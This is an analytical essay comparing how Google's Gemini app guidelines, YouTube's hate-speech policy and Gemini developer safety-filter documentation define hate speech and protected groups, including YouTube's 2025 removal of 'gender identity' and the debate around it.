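Google doesn't list protected groups in its Gemini app guidelines either, but it does refer to the law, which contains such lists. Its list of outputs that Gemini should avoid includes text that dehumanises people, or argues for "the discrimination of individuals or groups", because of a "legally protected characteristic". The next item is "Suggestions that protected groups are less than human or inferior", for example through "malicious comparisons to animals" or claims that a group is "fundamentally evil".

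Both items come under the heading "Harassment, incitement and discrimination". The words "hate" and "hatred" appear nowhere on the page, although Google uses them in its rules for YouTube, for sites that carry its ads and for users of its AI.

The part of the guidelines that contains the legal phrase also covers calls to attack, injure or kill "individuals or a group", as well as threats, bullying and malicious attacks, whoever the target is. Gemini should therefore refuse to write a leaflet urging people to beat up landlords, even though no law treats landlords as a protected group. The legal phrase matters for text that demeans people or argues for treating them worse without threatening anyone.

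### Dating the page

Google most likely published the guidelines on 25 July 2024. Axios' *Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot* (2024) reported that Google had shared the documents with Axios first and was releasing them publicly that day. Google (2024) announced the same day that people could "now read about our approach to Gemini" and find more details about the guidelines. Google also says it last updated a companion overview of the app on that date.

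Tom's Guide's *Gemini gets new rules of behavior* suggests there was an earlier version, because it called the documents "newly updated". That may refer to the overview, which Google describes as a living document, but "more details" would also fit a shorter page that Google had already published.

The phrase "legally protected characteristic" is first confirmed in an archived copy of the guidelines from 7 September 2024. It was very probably there in July, since that copy contains every sentence Axios quotes from the guidelines, but none of those sentences is about discrimination. A copy from 13 May 2026 has the same rules, with British spelling, a few small changes in phrasing and a doubled "are" corrected, so it looks like a regional edition. Between the two dates, Google rewrote its Prohibited Use Policy and replaced its AI Principles, but apparently didn't change these rules.

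### How much the wording owes to YouTube

YouTube's rule on dehumanisation predates the Gemini app guidelines. A copy of YouTube's policy from 4 May 2024 already banned "calling them subhuman, comparing them to animals, insects, pests, disease" and other non-human things. The table compares the three ideas in the guidelines with YouTube's current policy and the rules for sites that carry Google's ads.

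| Idea | Gemini app guidelines | YouTube | Publisher policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not human | "less than human", comparisons to animals | "subhuman", comparisons to animals and much else | "inhuman" |
| Inferior | "inferior" | "physically or mentally inferior" | "inferior" |
| Evil | "fundamentally evil" | "evil, corrupt, or malicious" | "worthy of being hated" |
| Who is protected | People with a "legally protected characteristic" | Nine entries | Nine attributes and a catch-all |

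YouTube has all three ideas in the same order, but in three separate rules. Google's publisher policy doesn't mention animals or evil, but it puts "inhuman" and "inferior" side by side, as the guidelines do with "less than human or inferior". It also forbids publishers to promote "discrimination of" people, where most writers would put "discrimination against", and the guidelines similarly have "the discrimination of individuals or groups". This similarity is too slight to prove copying, but it is some evidence that the wording didn't come from YouTube.

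Comparing people to animals is a standard example of dehumanisation that also appears in Facebook's rules, so a drafter could easily have thought of it without having read YouTube's policy.

The context exception is only weak evidence that the guidelines drew on YouTube's rules. The guidelines list "educational, documentary, artistic, or scientific applications", while YouTube puts "scientific" before "artistic", as Google's Prohibited Use Policy did five months later. Someone copying from YouTube's page would probably have kept its order, but someone who knew the phrase from work might not have.

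The guidelines also lack YouTube's bans on slurs, on claims of superiority that justify segregation, and on denying well-documented violent events. The closest equivalent to the last ban is a line on inaccurate news about ongoing violence, which wouldn't apply to a claim that the Sandy Hook shooting never happened.

Google's account of where the guidelines came from is too general to show whether they drew on YouTube's list. Google says they draw on work on "various Google products", and its announcement called them "grounded in our AI Principles". Crediting the AI Principles doesn't rule out YouTube as a source, because the LaMDA team also credited them for rules that included YouTube's whole list. But thirteen matching entries connect the LaMDA rules to YouTube's list, and the guidelines have no such matches.

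A shared internal framework is the more likely source. The first technical report on Google's Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), describes a "standard product policy framework", based on Google's experience with preventing harm, that products such as the chatbot apply. The passage calls the chatbot Gemini, a name it received only in February 2024, so Google must have revised the passage after the report first appeared. The list of groups did not reach the guidelines through this framework, but some of YouTube's thinking did if its policy team contributed to it.

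### Which law, and in which country

The guidelines don't specify a country, and anti-discrimination laws vary widely between countries. These laws also tend to apply in particular settings, such as work, housing or shops, so a characteristic can be protected when a company hires people but not when it serves them. Whether the phrase covers the four unusual entries on YouTube's list (veteran status, immigration status, caste and victims of violence) depends heavily on which law is used.

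Federal statutes in the United States strongly protect veterans at work, and Google's advertising list probably took the category from them. California's Fair Employment and Housing Act has also covered military and veteran status since 2014. The European Union's main directives on equal treatment cover racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation and sex, but not military service. India reserves some government jobs for former soldiers, but its constitution doesn't name them among the groups the state may not discriminate against. If a user asks for an essay arguing that companies should never hire veterans because they are dangerous, the essay would advocate discrimination that is illegal in Texas but probably legal in Mumbai.

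Immigration status is more complicated, because the law treats people differently according to it. The American Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, not people on temporary visas or without papers. It also forbids employers to knowingly hire anyone who isn't authorised to work, so an essay arguing that firms should turn away people without that authorisation would only restate federal law.

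California goes further in protecting customers through its Unruh Civil Rights Act, which bars businesses from discriminating on grounds that include citizenship and immigration status. So in Los Angeles, a post urging restaurants to refuse undocumented immigrants advocates discrimination based on a legally protected characteristic. In a state without such a law, that would depend on whether a court treated the refusal as discrimination by national origin or on some other ground.

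This also affects the man who wanted a monologue calling refugees vermin. The 1986 act protects refugees, at least as workers. The EU's racial equality directive expressly excludes treatment that arises from the legal status of people from outside the Union. But Germany's criminal law against incitement protects "sections of the population", and German courts have applied it to refugees. So in Germany, whether the guidelines cover refugees depends on which law "legally protected" refers to, the law on discrimination or the law on speech.

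Caste has the clearest protection in India. The constitution forbids the state to discriminate against citizens based on caste and guarantees access to shops and restaurants regardless of caste. A 1989 law on atrocities against the Scheduled Castes (the official term for most Dalit communities) and the Scheduled Tribes makes it a crime to humiliate members of these groups in public view. That law wouldn't cover a text that humiliates Brahmins, but caste would still be a protected characteristic under the constitution.

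No American federal statute names caste. In February 2023, Seattle became the first American city to ban caste discrimination. The same year, California's legislature passed SB 403, which would have added caste to the state's definition of ancestry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October, saying that existing categories such as ancestry and religion already covered caste. In much of the rest of the country, a Dalit worker would have to persuade a court that caste is a matter of race, religion or national origin.

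California law comes close to YouTube's entry for victims of violence, though they seem the least likely of the four groups to have legal protection. Under AB 2499, in force since January 2025, an employer may not discriminate against a worker because the worker or a family member is the victim of a "qualifying act of violence", which includes a shooting. Like YouTube's entry, the law covers kin, but it doesn't require a "major" event and applies only at work. Federal law protects some victims in narrower settings, such as tenants who have suffered domestic violence. The EU's directive on victims' rights gives victims of crime information, support and protection, but doesn't make being a victim a ground of discrimination.

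| | US federal law | California | EU law | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran status | Protected at work | Protected at work | Not named | Not named |
| Immigration status | Some groups protected at work | Named for customers of businesses | Outside the racial equality directive | Not named |
| Caste | Not named | Not named, but covered according to the governor | Not named, could count as ethnic origin | Named in the constitution |
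| Victims of violence | Narrow protections only | Victims and family protected at work | Rights as victims, not a ground of discrimination | Not named |

Only the California column shows some protection for all four. Google has its headquarters there, so a drafter thinking only of local law could have considered "legally protected characteristic" a fair summary of YouTube's list. But the guidelines don't refer to California, and the state's protection of caste depends on an interpretation of its law.

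Because the law varies from place to place, readers also need to know whose location counts. Suppose a man in Ohio asks Gemini for a speech arguing that Dalits in Bihar shouldn't be allowed to own shops. Caste is a protected characteristic in India, but no statute that applies in Ohio names it.

Because the guidelines refer to law, their scope can also change without an edit. When AB 2499 took effect, more people in California had a legally protected characteristic, but Google's page stayed the same. Comparing archived copies of the page would not reveal this change.

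Though narrower than YouTube's list in some ways, the phrase also covers characteristics that have no entry of their own on that list. American federal law protects genetic information and pregnancy at work, and the District of Columbia protects political affiliation and personal appearance. If the guidelines were applied literally there, Gemini would have to avoid arguing that a Democratic senator should hire only Democrats.

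### Two readings of "legally protected"

On a narrow reading, Google wants Gemini to protect only the groups that legislatures have recognised. This would explain the word "legally". Google was still using a broader phrase, "sensitive or protected characteristics", in its policy for Gemma in February 2024, and the Gemini guidelines drop "sensitive" and add "legally". YouTube, by contrast, describes its nine entries as indicating a protected status "under YouTube's policy", so the company openly makes the choice itself. Referring to the law lets Google leave that choice to elected bodies, which would be convenient for a company that politicians regularly accuse of bias.

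On a broad reading, "legally protected characteristic" is shorthand for the usual groups, and the people and programs that judge Gemini's answers apply it without consulting any statute. The scale of the service supports this reading. On the day the guidelines came out, Subramanya (2024) announced in *Gemini's big upgrade* that a new model was available in the app in more than 40 languages and over 230 countries and territories. Google could in principle use different filters in different places, but training a model to apply each place's discrimination law would be an enormous task, and nobody at Google has claimed to do it.

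YouTube also gives the broad reading some support, because it credits "existing laws", along with experts, for its own list. If staff elsewhere at Google think of these groups in the same way, they may call them "legally protected" without meaning to exclude any.

The best evidence of how Google applies its standard is in the reports and model cards (short documents on a model's design and testing) that it publishes with new models. These omit the word "legally". The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives the relevant category as "Hate speech (e.g., dehumanizing members of protected groups)". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (March 2026) use the same words. None of the three documents lists the groups or mentions a country's law.

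This wording probably still applies to later models. The safety policy sections of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash* only refer readers to the card for the previous model. Readers who trace these references back to find out what counts as hate speech for a current model reach the same undefined term, "protected groups".

The cards support the broad reading, but they describe policies for the models, which developers also use in their own products, while the app guidelines cover one product. The cards also list hate speech and harassment as separate categories, whereas the guidelines put discrimination and harassment together. Reviewers of the app could have instructions to count only characteristics that the law protects, although it would be strange for Google to train a model on one idea of protected groups and judge its chatbot by another.

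The published test results can't show whether Gemini protects any of the four groups. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind reports a single automated score for text across all its safety policies, from child abuse to medical advice. Lower is better, and the score fell by 10.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind reports a rise of 1.17 percentage points over its predecessor. A model could become much worse at recognising insults to Dalits without visibly affecting either figure. A separate score covers safety in several languages, which matters for caste because abusers often mix languages. But that score also combines all the policies, and the model cards don't name the languages.

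The definition of "protected", which Google hasn't published, affects the safety results. When a score gets worse, Google DeepMind has people review the flagged answers, and it reports that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Suppose the automated test flags an answer that compares veterans to stray dogs. A reviewer who considers veterans a protected group would count it as a real failure, while one who doesn't might call it a false positive.

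Google's human testers also check for problems that its written rules don't cover. For Gemini 3 Pro, they examined more "potential issues outside of our strict policies" than before and found no egregious concerns. These issues could have included abuse of a group without legal protection, so Google may check for such abuse even if it defines "legally protected characteristic" narrowly.

The broad reading is more likely in practice, because a single standard for all countries is much easier to train and test, and Google's technical documents use one. But that standard may not include all of YouTube's groups. A rater in California who sees "protected groups" will immediately think of race and religion, and perhaps of veterans. She may not think of caste, and is unlikely to think of the parents of murdered children unless someone has given her a list.

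## YouTube shortens its list in early 2025

YouTube's hate-speech policy names the protected groups, unlike Google's AI rules, but its list is now shorter. A copy of the policy from 4 May 2024 has thirteen entries and the current version has nine, mostly because YouTube merged entries.

| May 2024 | Current list |
|---|---|
| Caste; Ethnicity; Race | Caste, Ethnicity, or Race |
| Sex/Gender; Sexual Orientation | Sex, Gender, or Sexual Orientation |
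| Gender Identity and Expression | (absent) |
| Age; Disability; Nationality; Immigration Status; Religion; Victims of a major violent event and their kin; Veteran Status | The same seven entries, in alphabetical order |

Mergers account for three of the four missing entries, and they kept all the original wording. YouTube removed the fourth, gender identity and expression, which it had protected by name since 2008. Caste, immigration status, veteran status and victims of violent events all remain on the list. Caste now shares an entry, but the "or" keeps it a separate ground, so a video calling Dalits inferior still breaks the rule.

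In the new order, immigration status no longer follows race, and victims no longer come before veterans. Those two oddities had linked the LaMDA rules to YouTube's list. If someone copied the current list into an AI policy, the merged entries would now be the best sign of copying.

### Dating an edit that YouTube didn't announce

YouTube deleted "gender identity" between 29 January and 6 February 2025, according to the archived copies compared in The Advocate's *Advocates cry foul after YouTube quietly removes ‘gender identity’ from hate speech*. The later copy already had sex, gender and sexual orientation in one entry. YouTube also merged caste, ethnicity and race after 4 May 2024 and before 12 March 2026, most likely in the same edit, since the two merged entries have the same format.

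The journalist Taylor Lorenz first reported the deletion in her newsletter, User Mag, on 3 April 2025. By then the new text had been public for eight or nine weeks.

YouTube's log of policy updates has no entry for this edit. It does list a ban on false claims about past Brazilian presidential elections, which took effect on 31 January, within the same eight days. YouTube might be expected to leave the edit out if it thought it was only tidying the page, but the missing entry doesn't show that enforcement stayed the same, because the log also omits the higher threshold for removing public-interest videos that YouTube gave its moderators in December 2024.

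### The example about mental illness

User Mag also found that YouTube had deleted one of its examples of hate speech. According to Tubefilter's *YouTube’s removal of “gender identity” from hate speech rules*, the example was a claim that belonging to a protected group was "just a form of mental illness" that needed to be cured. LGBTQ advocates wondered whether YouTube now permitted this common attack on transgender people.

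Even without the deleted example, YouTube still forbids claims that people are "physically or mentally inferior, deficient, or diseased" because of their protected status. A video calling gay people mentally ill would still break this rule. Whether the same video about transgender people would break it depends on whether "gender" in the list of protected groups covers gender identity, so the dispute about the example is part of the dispute about the list.

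Meta, which owns Facebook, changed its rules more openly than YouTube. *LinkedIn Joins Meta and YouTube in Abandoning Policies Designed to Counter Anti-Trans Hate* (Olson, 2025) quotes the passage in which Meta allows "allegations of mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". Meta made this exception while keeping gender identity on its list of protected characteristics, so a longer list does not guarantee stronger protection. YouTube deleted gender identity from its list but wrote no such exception.

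While preparing its *2026 Social Media Safety Index*, GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, also found that YouTube's policies no longer had an explicit exception for LGBTQ people who use slurs about themselves as self-expression. GLAAD doesn't say when this changed, so it may be unrelated to the edit of early 2025. A gay comedian who uses such a slur in a joke about himself would now have to rely on the general context exception.

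### Copy edits or a lost protection

A YouTube spokesperson told User Mag that the changes were "regular copy edits". The company told The Advocate that its hate-speech policies hadn't changed and that User Mag had mischaracterised the edits. Tubefilter received the same assurance by email.

There is a reasonable case for this account. YouTube's 2019 FAQ left out gender identity while the policy protected it, so somebody at the company was apparently using "gender" broadly long before the edit. YouTube can also drop an attribute from the list and still protect it in practice. It may have done this with nationality between 2008 and 2014, when its tips for users seem to have still treated nationality as protected. Google's rules for sites that carry its ads still listed gender identity in December 2025, which would be odd if the company had decided to stop protecting transgender people everywhere.

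GLAAD's main point concerns the published wording of the policy. Its *2025 Social Media Safety Index* (2025) calls it "an objective fact" that the policy no longer expressly protects gender identity. Olson, who runs GLAAD's social media safety programme, argues that companies publish rules so that users know them and moderators can follow them. She asks why a company would remove a policy and still enforce it. In a statement she quotes from User Mag, GLAAD said that if YouTube does still protect people on the basis of gender identity, YouTube should continue to say so in its public policy.

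The wording of the edit supports GLAAD's position. If YouTube only wanted fewer entries, it could have written "Sex, Gender, Gender Identity, or Sexual Orientation", just as it kept all three words when it merged caste, ethnicity and race. In 2024, a transgender woman reporting a hateful video could point to an entry that described her, but because the list is closed, she now depends on the moderator reading "gender" broadly. Samantha Lux, a transgender YouTuber whose comments The Advocate reprints, thinks people will take a ban on hate based on gender to be about discrimination against women.

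Google's advertising rules also support GLAAD on this point. They list gender and gender identity separately, so whoever wrote them evidently didn't think "gender" made "gender identity" unnecessary.

GLAAD's claim about motive is harder to support. It told User Mag that the removal appeared to be "a responsive alignment with the anti-LGBTQ agenda of Project 2025", a conservative plan for government. President Trump signed an order on 20 January 2025 recognising only two sexes and directing federal agencies to remove references to gender identity. YouTube made its edit between nine and seventeen days later.

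The order didn't apply to YouTube, but Google followed another of Trump's orders by renaming the Gulf of Mexico for users in the United States. On 5 February, within the period when YouTube made the edit, the BBC and The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was dropping its diversity hiring targets.

This evidence is circumstantial, and some details don't fit. Olson writes that the edit "aligns exactly" with Project 2025, but that plan also called for deleting "sexual orientation", which YouTube kept. YouTube also kept immigration status, which someone trying to please the administration would have had at least as much reason to remove. Political caution may still explain why the editor chose this phrase to remove, since a company can delete words that attract criticism without changing what its moderators do.

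The deletion made the public rule less clear about whom it protects, so "copy edits" is a poor description of it. But YouTube's claim that enforcement hasn't changed could still be true.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The best evidence of whether enforcement changed would be the instructions YouTube gave its moderators before and after the edit. YouTube is right about enforcement if both versions treat gender identity as part of gender, and GLAAD's fear is justified if the later version drops it. Such material sometimes leaks, as it did when The New York Times reported on the threshold for public-interest videos.

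In one decision in that leaked material, moderators counted a slur about a transgender person as a violation, which slightly favours YouTube. But they were applying the harassment policy, which protects individuals in other ways too, and they may have made the decision before the list changed.

YouTube could also publish its removals by attribute, which it has never done. Without those figures, outsiders could report pairs of existing videos that make the same attack on different groups. If YouTube removed videos calling gay people a disease but regularly left up equivalent videos about transgender people, that would be strong evidence that it protects transgender people less.

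It would still not prove that the edit caused the gap, because the gap might already have existed in 2024. Comparing removals before and after the edit would also be difficult, because YouTube had raised the public-interest threshold about six weeks earlier. That change alone could have reduced removals of videos attacking transgender people.

### GLAAD's scores for YouTube

GLAAD gives each large platform an annual score out of 100 for its policies on LGBTQ safety, privacy and expression. YouTube's score was 58 in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. These scores don't show that the new hate-speech policy caused a steep decline.

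The first drop, from 2024 to 2025, is hard to interpret because GLAAD (2025) revised its method extensively and warns that the two years' scores are "not directly comparable". GLAAD does report a comparable fall of 11 points from 2025 to 2026. But in its 2025 assessment it had already criticised YouTube's removal of gender identity from the list, so the removal probably explains little of the later fall.

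GLAAD gives several other reasons. In 2025 Google led the other companies on workforce diversity because it had published data on its LGBTQ employees and a commitment to diversify. It then failed to renew the commitment and stopped publishing the data. GLAAD also notes that Google's statements about training moderators and about an internal inclusion group date from early 2023, and it's no longer clear whether the training or the group still exists.

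Part of the fall in YouTube's score comes from a stricter standard. In 2025, GLAAD gave Google full credit for its restrictions on targeting ads by sexual orientation or gender identity. In 2026, GLAAD required a complete ban for full credit, across all products and regardless of who compiled the audience. It lowered YouTube's score because Google's policy exempts audiences that Google defines itself.

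The score averages 14 indicators, so each is worth about seven points if they are weighted equally. Losing most of the credit for diversity and ad targeting could therefore explain the whole 11-point drop, even if YouTube had not changed its hate-speech policy.

GLAAD's total scores are a poor guide to platforms' hate-speech policies. In 2026, Instagram got 41, Facebook 40 and Threads 39, all well above YouTube, although Meta expressly allows users to call LGBTQ people mentally ill. GLAAD also assesses only public policies, not enforcement, so its scores can't show whether YouTube's moderators changed what they do.

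### Which rules apply to YouTube's own AI tools

YouTube has generative AI tools, including Google's Veo model, which makes clips for Shorts, YouTube's short-video format. On its help page for these tools, YouTube requires users to follow its Terms of Service and Community Guidelines. Those guidelines include the hate-speech policy, which YouTube says applies to videos, comments and "any other YouTube product or feature". The nine-entry list therefore covers these AI tools.

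YouTube's *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features* also makes creators responsible for ensuring that what they publish follows the guidelines, even if they made it with YouTube's own tools. A leaflet from 2024 or later describes the guidelines as YouTube's "rules of the road for all content", including content made with AI.

The list certainly binds users of YouTube's tools. The Prohibited Use Policy may also apply, though none of these passages mentions it, because it concerns people's use of generative AI in Google's products, and Google is the legal provider of YouTube's AI features. But if the policy covers only products whose own terms refer to it, these help pages give no reason to think it applies on YouTube.

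A request to the same kind of model can therefore fall under different rules depending on where someone makes it. Suppose a man wants a clip showing refugees as rats. If he makes it with Veo in Shorts, YouTube's policy applies, which names immigration status and bans comparing protected groups to animals or pests. If he uses the Gemini app instead, the rule forbids "hatred or hate speech" without naming any group. YouTube's list applies to a clip made there only if he uploads it to YouTube.

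The Shorts tool may also refuse a user's prompt before generating anything. YouTube says it may block prompts that violate its policies or "touch on sensitive topics". The second category is broader than hate speech, so a refusal doesn't show that the user broke a rule. A student making a clip about caste discrimination for school could get the same refusal as someone who wants to insult Dalits. YouTube doesn't say whether its software checks prompts against the nine entries or uses another definition of hatred.

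It is less clear what happens to a hateful clip that a user never publishes on YouTube. Shorts lets people save a generated clip to their phone, and they can then share it on another site. YouTube requires people to follow its guidelines when they use its tools, which should cover this. But the penalties it describes are removal and a strike, and YouTube can't remove a clip that was never on its site. The company stores prompts and outputs with a user's account for up to 18 months by default, so it would often have a record of what the person made.

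The 2025 edit therefore affects AI-generated content too. A user who uses Shorts to generate a clip showing transgender people as vermin can argue that YouTube's closed list doesn't include them. That argument wouldn't work under the Prohibited Use Policy, because its ban on hatred doesn't list protected groups.

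## How Gemini's safety filters define hate speech, 2023 to 2026

Many people use Gemini models through other companies' software, such as a game or a shop's online assistant. Google offers developers of this software adjustable safety filters, including one for hate speech. Google has described this filter in several ways, and one current description includes a list of protected attributes.

### What an adjustable filter does

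A safety filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It runs on Google's servers, separately from the model that writes the answers. For each category of harm, it rates the probability that a prompt or answer belongs to it as negligible, low, medium or high. The developer sets a threshold for blocking. If the threshold is medium, Google blocks anything rated medium or high.

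The Gemini API rates how likely content is to be harmful, not how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher rating than "The robot slashed me up", although the slashing is arguably worse. The hate speech filter could likewise block a crude joke about the French and miss a veiled call to burn down a refugee hostel. For its cloud customers, Google also calculates a severity score and uses both scores by default.

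These filters used to be on by default. In the PaLM API, an earlier service, they blocked text with even a low probability of being derogatory. By July 2024, the default for Gemini models was to block text with a medium or higher probability. By November 2025, the filters blocked nothing by default in most categories for Google's newer stable models, and they are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and all later models. Google's reason is "the model's inherent safety", meaning that the model itself should refuse most harmful requests.

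The definition of hate speech therefore applies only in applications whose developers have turned the filter on. Google always blocks some harms, including child exploitation and help with cyberattacks, but hate speech is not one of them. Developers who leave the filter off must still follow Google's Prohibited Use Policy.

Developers can have good reasons for loosening a filter. Google's PaLM documentation gives the example of an app for anti-harassment training, which might need derogatory text for its exercises. The developer decides in advance whether to allow such material for every user of the app, whereas a YouTube moderator would decide whether it qualified for the context exception.

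### The PaLM definition

The PaLM API had six adjustable categories, none of them named hate speech. The closest was "Derogatory", which Google defined as "Negative or harmful comments targeting identity and/or protected attributes". Copies of Google's documentation from 18 April and 4 May 2024 have this definition, with a small difference in the ending. The definition probably dates from 2023, when Google opened the API to developers.

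The definition is much closer to Perspective's than to YouTube's. It opens like Perspective's definition of an identity attack, but says "harmful" instead of "hateful". The next PaLM category, "Toxic", covered content that was "rude, disrespectful, or profane", and Perspective's description of toxicity also starts with rude and disrespectful comments. The PaLM documentation refers developers to Perspective for further reading. Whoever wrote these definitions very probably had Perspective's in mind.

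Perspective's definition doesn't mention protected attributes, so that part of Gemini's definition came from somewhere else, but the term is too common to trace. It also adds little, because "and/or" means a comment only has to target someone's identity. An insult to Dalits or veterans fits the definition whether or not Google considers caste or military service a protected attribute.

### When "hate speech" meant rudeness

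Google kept the PaLM descriptions for Gemini but put them under new names. The table shows where two of them ended up.

| Description | PaLM API | Gemini API, July 2024 and November 2025 | Google Cloud guide, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments targeting identity or protected attributes | Derogatory | Harassment | Hate Speech |
| Rude, disrespectful or profane content | Toxic | Hate speech | (absent) |

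Under the definitions in the Gemini API documentation, profanity aimed at no one counted as hate speech, and a racist insult counted as harassment. This was most likely a mistake. The first two rows of the PaLM table were "Derogatory" and "Toxic", and the first two rows of the Gemini table were "Harassment" and "Hate speech". Somebody seems to have replaced the names without changing the descriptions.

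Google's code supports this explanation. The April 2024 API reference lists the PaLM and Gemini categories together under separate numbers. "Derogatory" is number 1 and "Harassment" is number 7, so the Gemini category was not just the PaLM category under a new name. In the source code of a developer library, Google also labels the sentence about identity as belonging to PaLM. The API reference describes Gemini's category only as "Hate speech and content", which isn't wrong but doesn't help developers.

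Sample results in Google's cloud documentation also suggest that the hate-speech filter didn't measure rudeness. In the example, a developer tells Gemini 2.5 Flash to be "as mean as possible" and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. One result has a probability score of about 0.72 out of 1 for harassment, high enough for Google to block the answer, but below 0.0001 for hate speech. In another result for the same request, both scores are close to zero. If the filter had treated disrespect as hate speech, at least one of the two hate-speech scores should have been high. However, this is only one prompt, and the filter in the Gemini API may not be identical to the one for cloud customers.

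The mistake could have misled careful developers. For example, a developer making a pirate game in 2025 might have wanted the characters to swear but not to insult anyone's race. Following the documentation, she would have relaxed the hate speech filter to allow swearing and tightened the harassment filter to block racism. If the hate speech filter did detect hate speech, she would have weakened the protection she most wanted. The wrong descriptions were online on both 19 July 2024 and 4 November 2025, so they probably stayed up for more than fifteen months.

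### A sentence from the older hate-speech rules

In October 2026, the Gemini API documentation defined hate speech in a new way, as content that "promotes violence or incites hatred against individuals or groups based on certain attributes". This definition is much closer to Google's older rules for user content than to Perspective's definition.

Google's technical reference for cloud customers, *HarmCategory*, also uses the new sentence, which helps to date it. On 5 September 2025, its only description of the hate speech category was "The harm category is hate speech". Google had replaced this with the new sentence by 25 May 2026, and a copy from Google's Chinese site had the same text on 28 August. The new descriptions of harassment and dangerous content are also identical in the two sets of documentation, so Google probably updated both sets together. If so, the change happened between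 4 November 2025, when the Gemini API documentation still had the old text, and 25 May 2026.

| | Conduct | Target | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2014 | "promotes violence or hatred" | "against individuals or groups" | "based on certain attributes" |
| Google Play | Promoting violence or inciting hatred | Individuals or groups | Eleven attributes and a catch-all |
| Gemini API, October 2026 | "promotes violence or incites hatred" | "against individuals or groups" | "based on certain attributes" |

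The Gemini definition contains all twelve words of YouTube's 2014 definition in the same order and adds only "incites". A match this long is very unlikely to be chance. It is the closest match between any of the filter definitions and YouTube's policy.

The Gemini definition could have come from a source other than YouTube. Google Play's rule for apps uses the same two verbs, which would explain "incites". Before 2017, Google's rule for sites with its ads also combined inciting hatred with promoting violence, though in the opposite order. A writer summarizing Play's rule in one line could easily have replaced its long list with "certain attributes".

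Someone who copied from YouTube's page in 2025 or 2026 would also have needed to change "any of the following attributes" back to the 2014 wording. Play's rule is therefore slightly more likely to be the direct source, unless the writer worked from an old internal text. YouTube's definition may still be an indirect source of the sentence if Play's rule drew on it.

Whichever rule the Gemini API documentation's definition of hate speech came from, it omits that rule's list of protected attributes. YouTube and Google Play both name the attributes they protect, so a reader can check whether caste is among them. The Gemini documentation refers to "certain attributes", which suggests that a definite set exists, but Google doesn't identify it.

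The new sentence also describes a narrower kind of speech. "People from that village are too stupid to vote" is a negative comment that targets identity, so it clearly fits the PaLM definition, but it doesn't promote violence, and whether it incites hatred is debatable.

The filter itself may not have become narrower when Google rewrote the definition. Google doesn't update the filters of released models, so the filter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out before September 2025, should have stayed the same.

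### Firebase's list

Firebase, Google's set of tools for building mobile and web apps, lets developers add Gemini to their apps. An October 2026 copy of Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* defines hate speech for these developers as content that "attacks, demeans, promotes hatred, or incites violence" against people based on protected attributes. Its examples of protected attributes are nearly the same as those in the publisher-policy list.

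| Firebase | Google's publisher policy | YouTube's current list |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Race or ethnic origin | Age |
| Ethnic origin | (in the entry above) | Caste, ethnicity, or race |
| Religion | Religion | Disability |
| Disability | Disability | Immigration status |
| Age | Age | Nationality |
| Nationality | Nationality | Religion |
| Veteran status | Veteran status | Sex, gender, or sexual orientation |
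| Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation | Veteran status |
| (absent) | Gender | Victims of a major violent event and their kin |
| Gender identity | Gender identity | (absent) |
| (absent) | Catch-all on systemic discrimination | (absent) |

Firebase's list is the publisher policy's list with the first entry split in two and "gender" and the catch-all removed. YouTube's list is alphabetical and would have to be completely reordered to match Firebase's. It also lacks "gender identity", which YouTube deleted in early 2025, before Google added the examples to the Firebase documentation.

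Google Play's policy is a less likely source for Firebase's list than for the Gemini API's sentence. Firebase's list omits caste and immigration status, which are in Play's list but not in Google's publisher policy for ads. None of the three lists includes victims of violent events.

The older and newer versions of the publisher list differ in order only in where they put "gender". Firebase's list omits that word, so it is harder to tell which version the writer used, and the list could equally come from an old text such as the 2016 rules for Google+. YouTube's list had a similar order before 2019, but the writer is unlikely to have used a version that was at least six years out of date when the publisher policy was current.

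The verbs also suggest some borrowing from older rules. In 2008 YouTube banned speech that "attacks or demeans a group", and Firebase's definition starts with the same two verbs. But these are ordinary words for describing abuse, and Google had used them together for so long that the writer could have chosen them without knowing their source. Firebase also has "promotes hatred" and "incites violence", while the Gemini API has the verbs in the opposite order. The writer seems more likely to have rephrased familiar material than to have copied one document.

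Google added the definitions and the list to its Firebase documentation at some point in the seventeen months after 21 May 2025, but the exact date is uncertain. An earlier version of the page from that day, *Understand and use safety settings*, has neither. An Italian version, *Comprendere e utilizzare le impostazioni di sicurezza*, still had the older layout in June 2026. The list may therefore be only a few months old, but translations often lag behind the English text.

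The words "such as" make Firebase's list open-ended, so hatred of Dalits, immigrants or survivors of a shooting can still count as hate speech. So can hatred of women, whom the list covers only if "gender identity" includes gender. YouTube's list includes gender but not gender identity.

Firebase's definition of harassment could also fill some of these gaps, because it covers abusive comments "targeting an individual or identity" without listing protected groups. A developer who wants to block caste abuse would therefore do better to turn on both the harassment and hate-speech filters than to rely on the hate-speech filter alone.

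### Three definitions for one category

Google's developer documents used three definitions of the same category during 2026. The cloud guide still had the PaLM sentence on 25 July, two months after the cloud reference switched to the new one.

| Documentation | What counts as hate speech | Which groups |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud guide, July 2026 | Negative or harmful comments | Identity or protected attributes, no list |
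| Gemini API, October 2026 | Promoting violence or inciting hatred | "Certain attributes", no list |
| Firebase, October 2026 | Attacking, demeaning, promoting hatred or inciting violence | Protected attributes, with nine examples |

Apps built with Firebase send their requests to the Gemini API or Google's cloud platform and use those services' filters, but Firebase has its own definition of hate speech. A filter can't match all three definitions exactly. A poem that mocks old people as useless would meet Firebase's definition because it demeans them for their age, but it would meet the Gemini API's definition only if it incited hatred.

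The definitions also can't show how well a filter recognises abuse of a particular group. A classifier usually learns from examples that people have labelled, so it may miss caste insults if few of those examples include them. Adding "caste" to the Firebase documentation would clarify Google's intention but wouldn't improve the filter.

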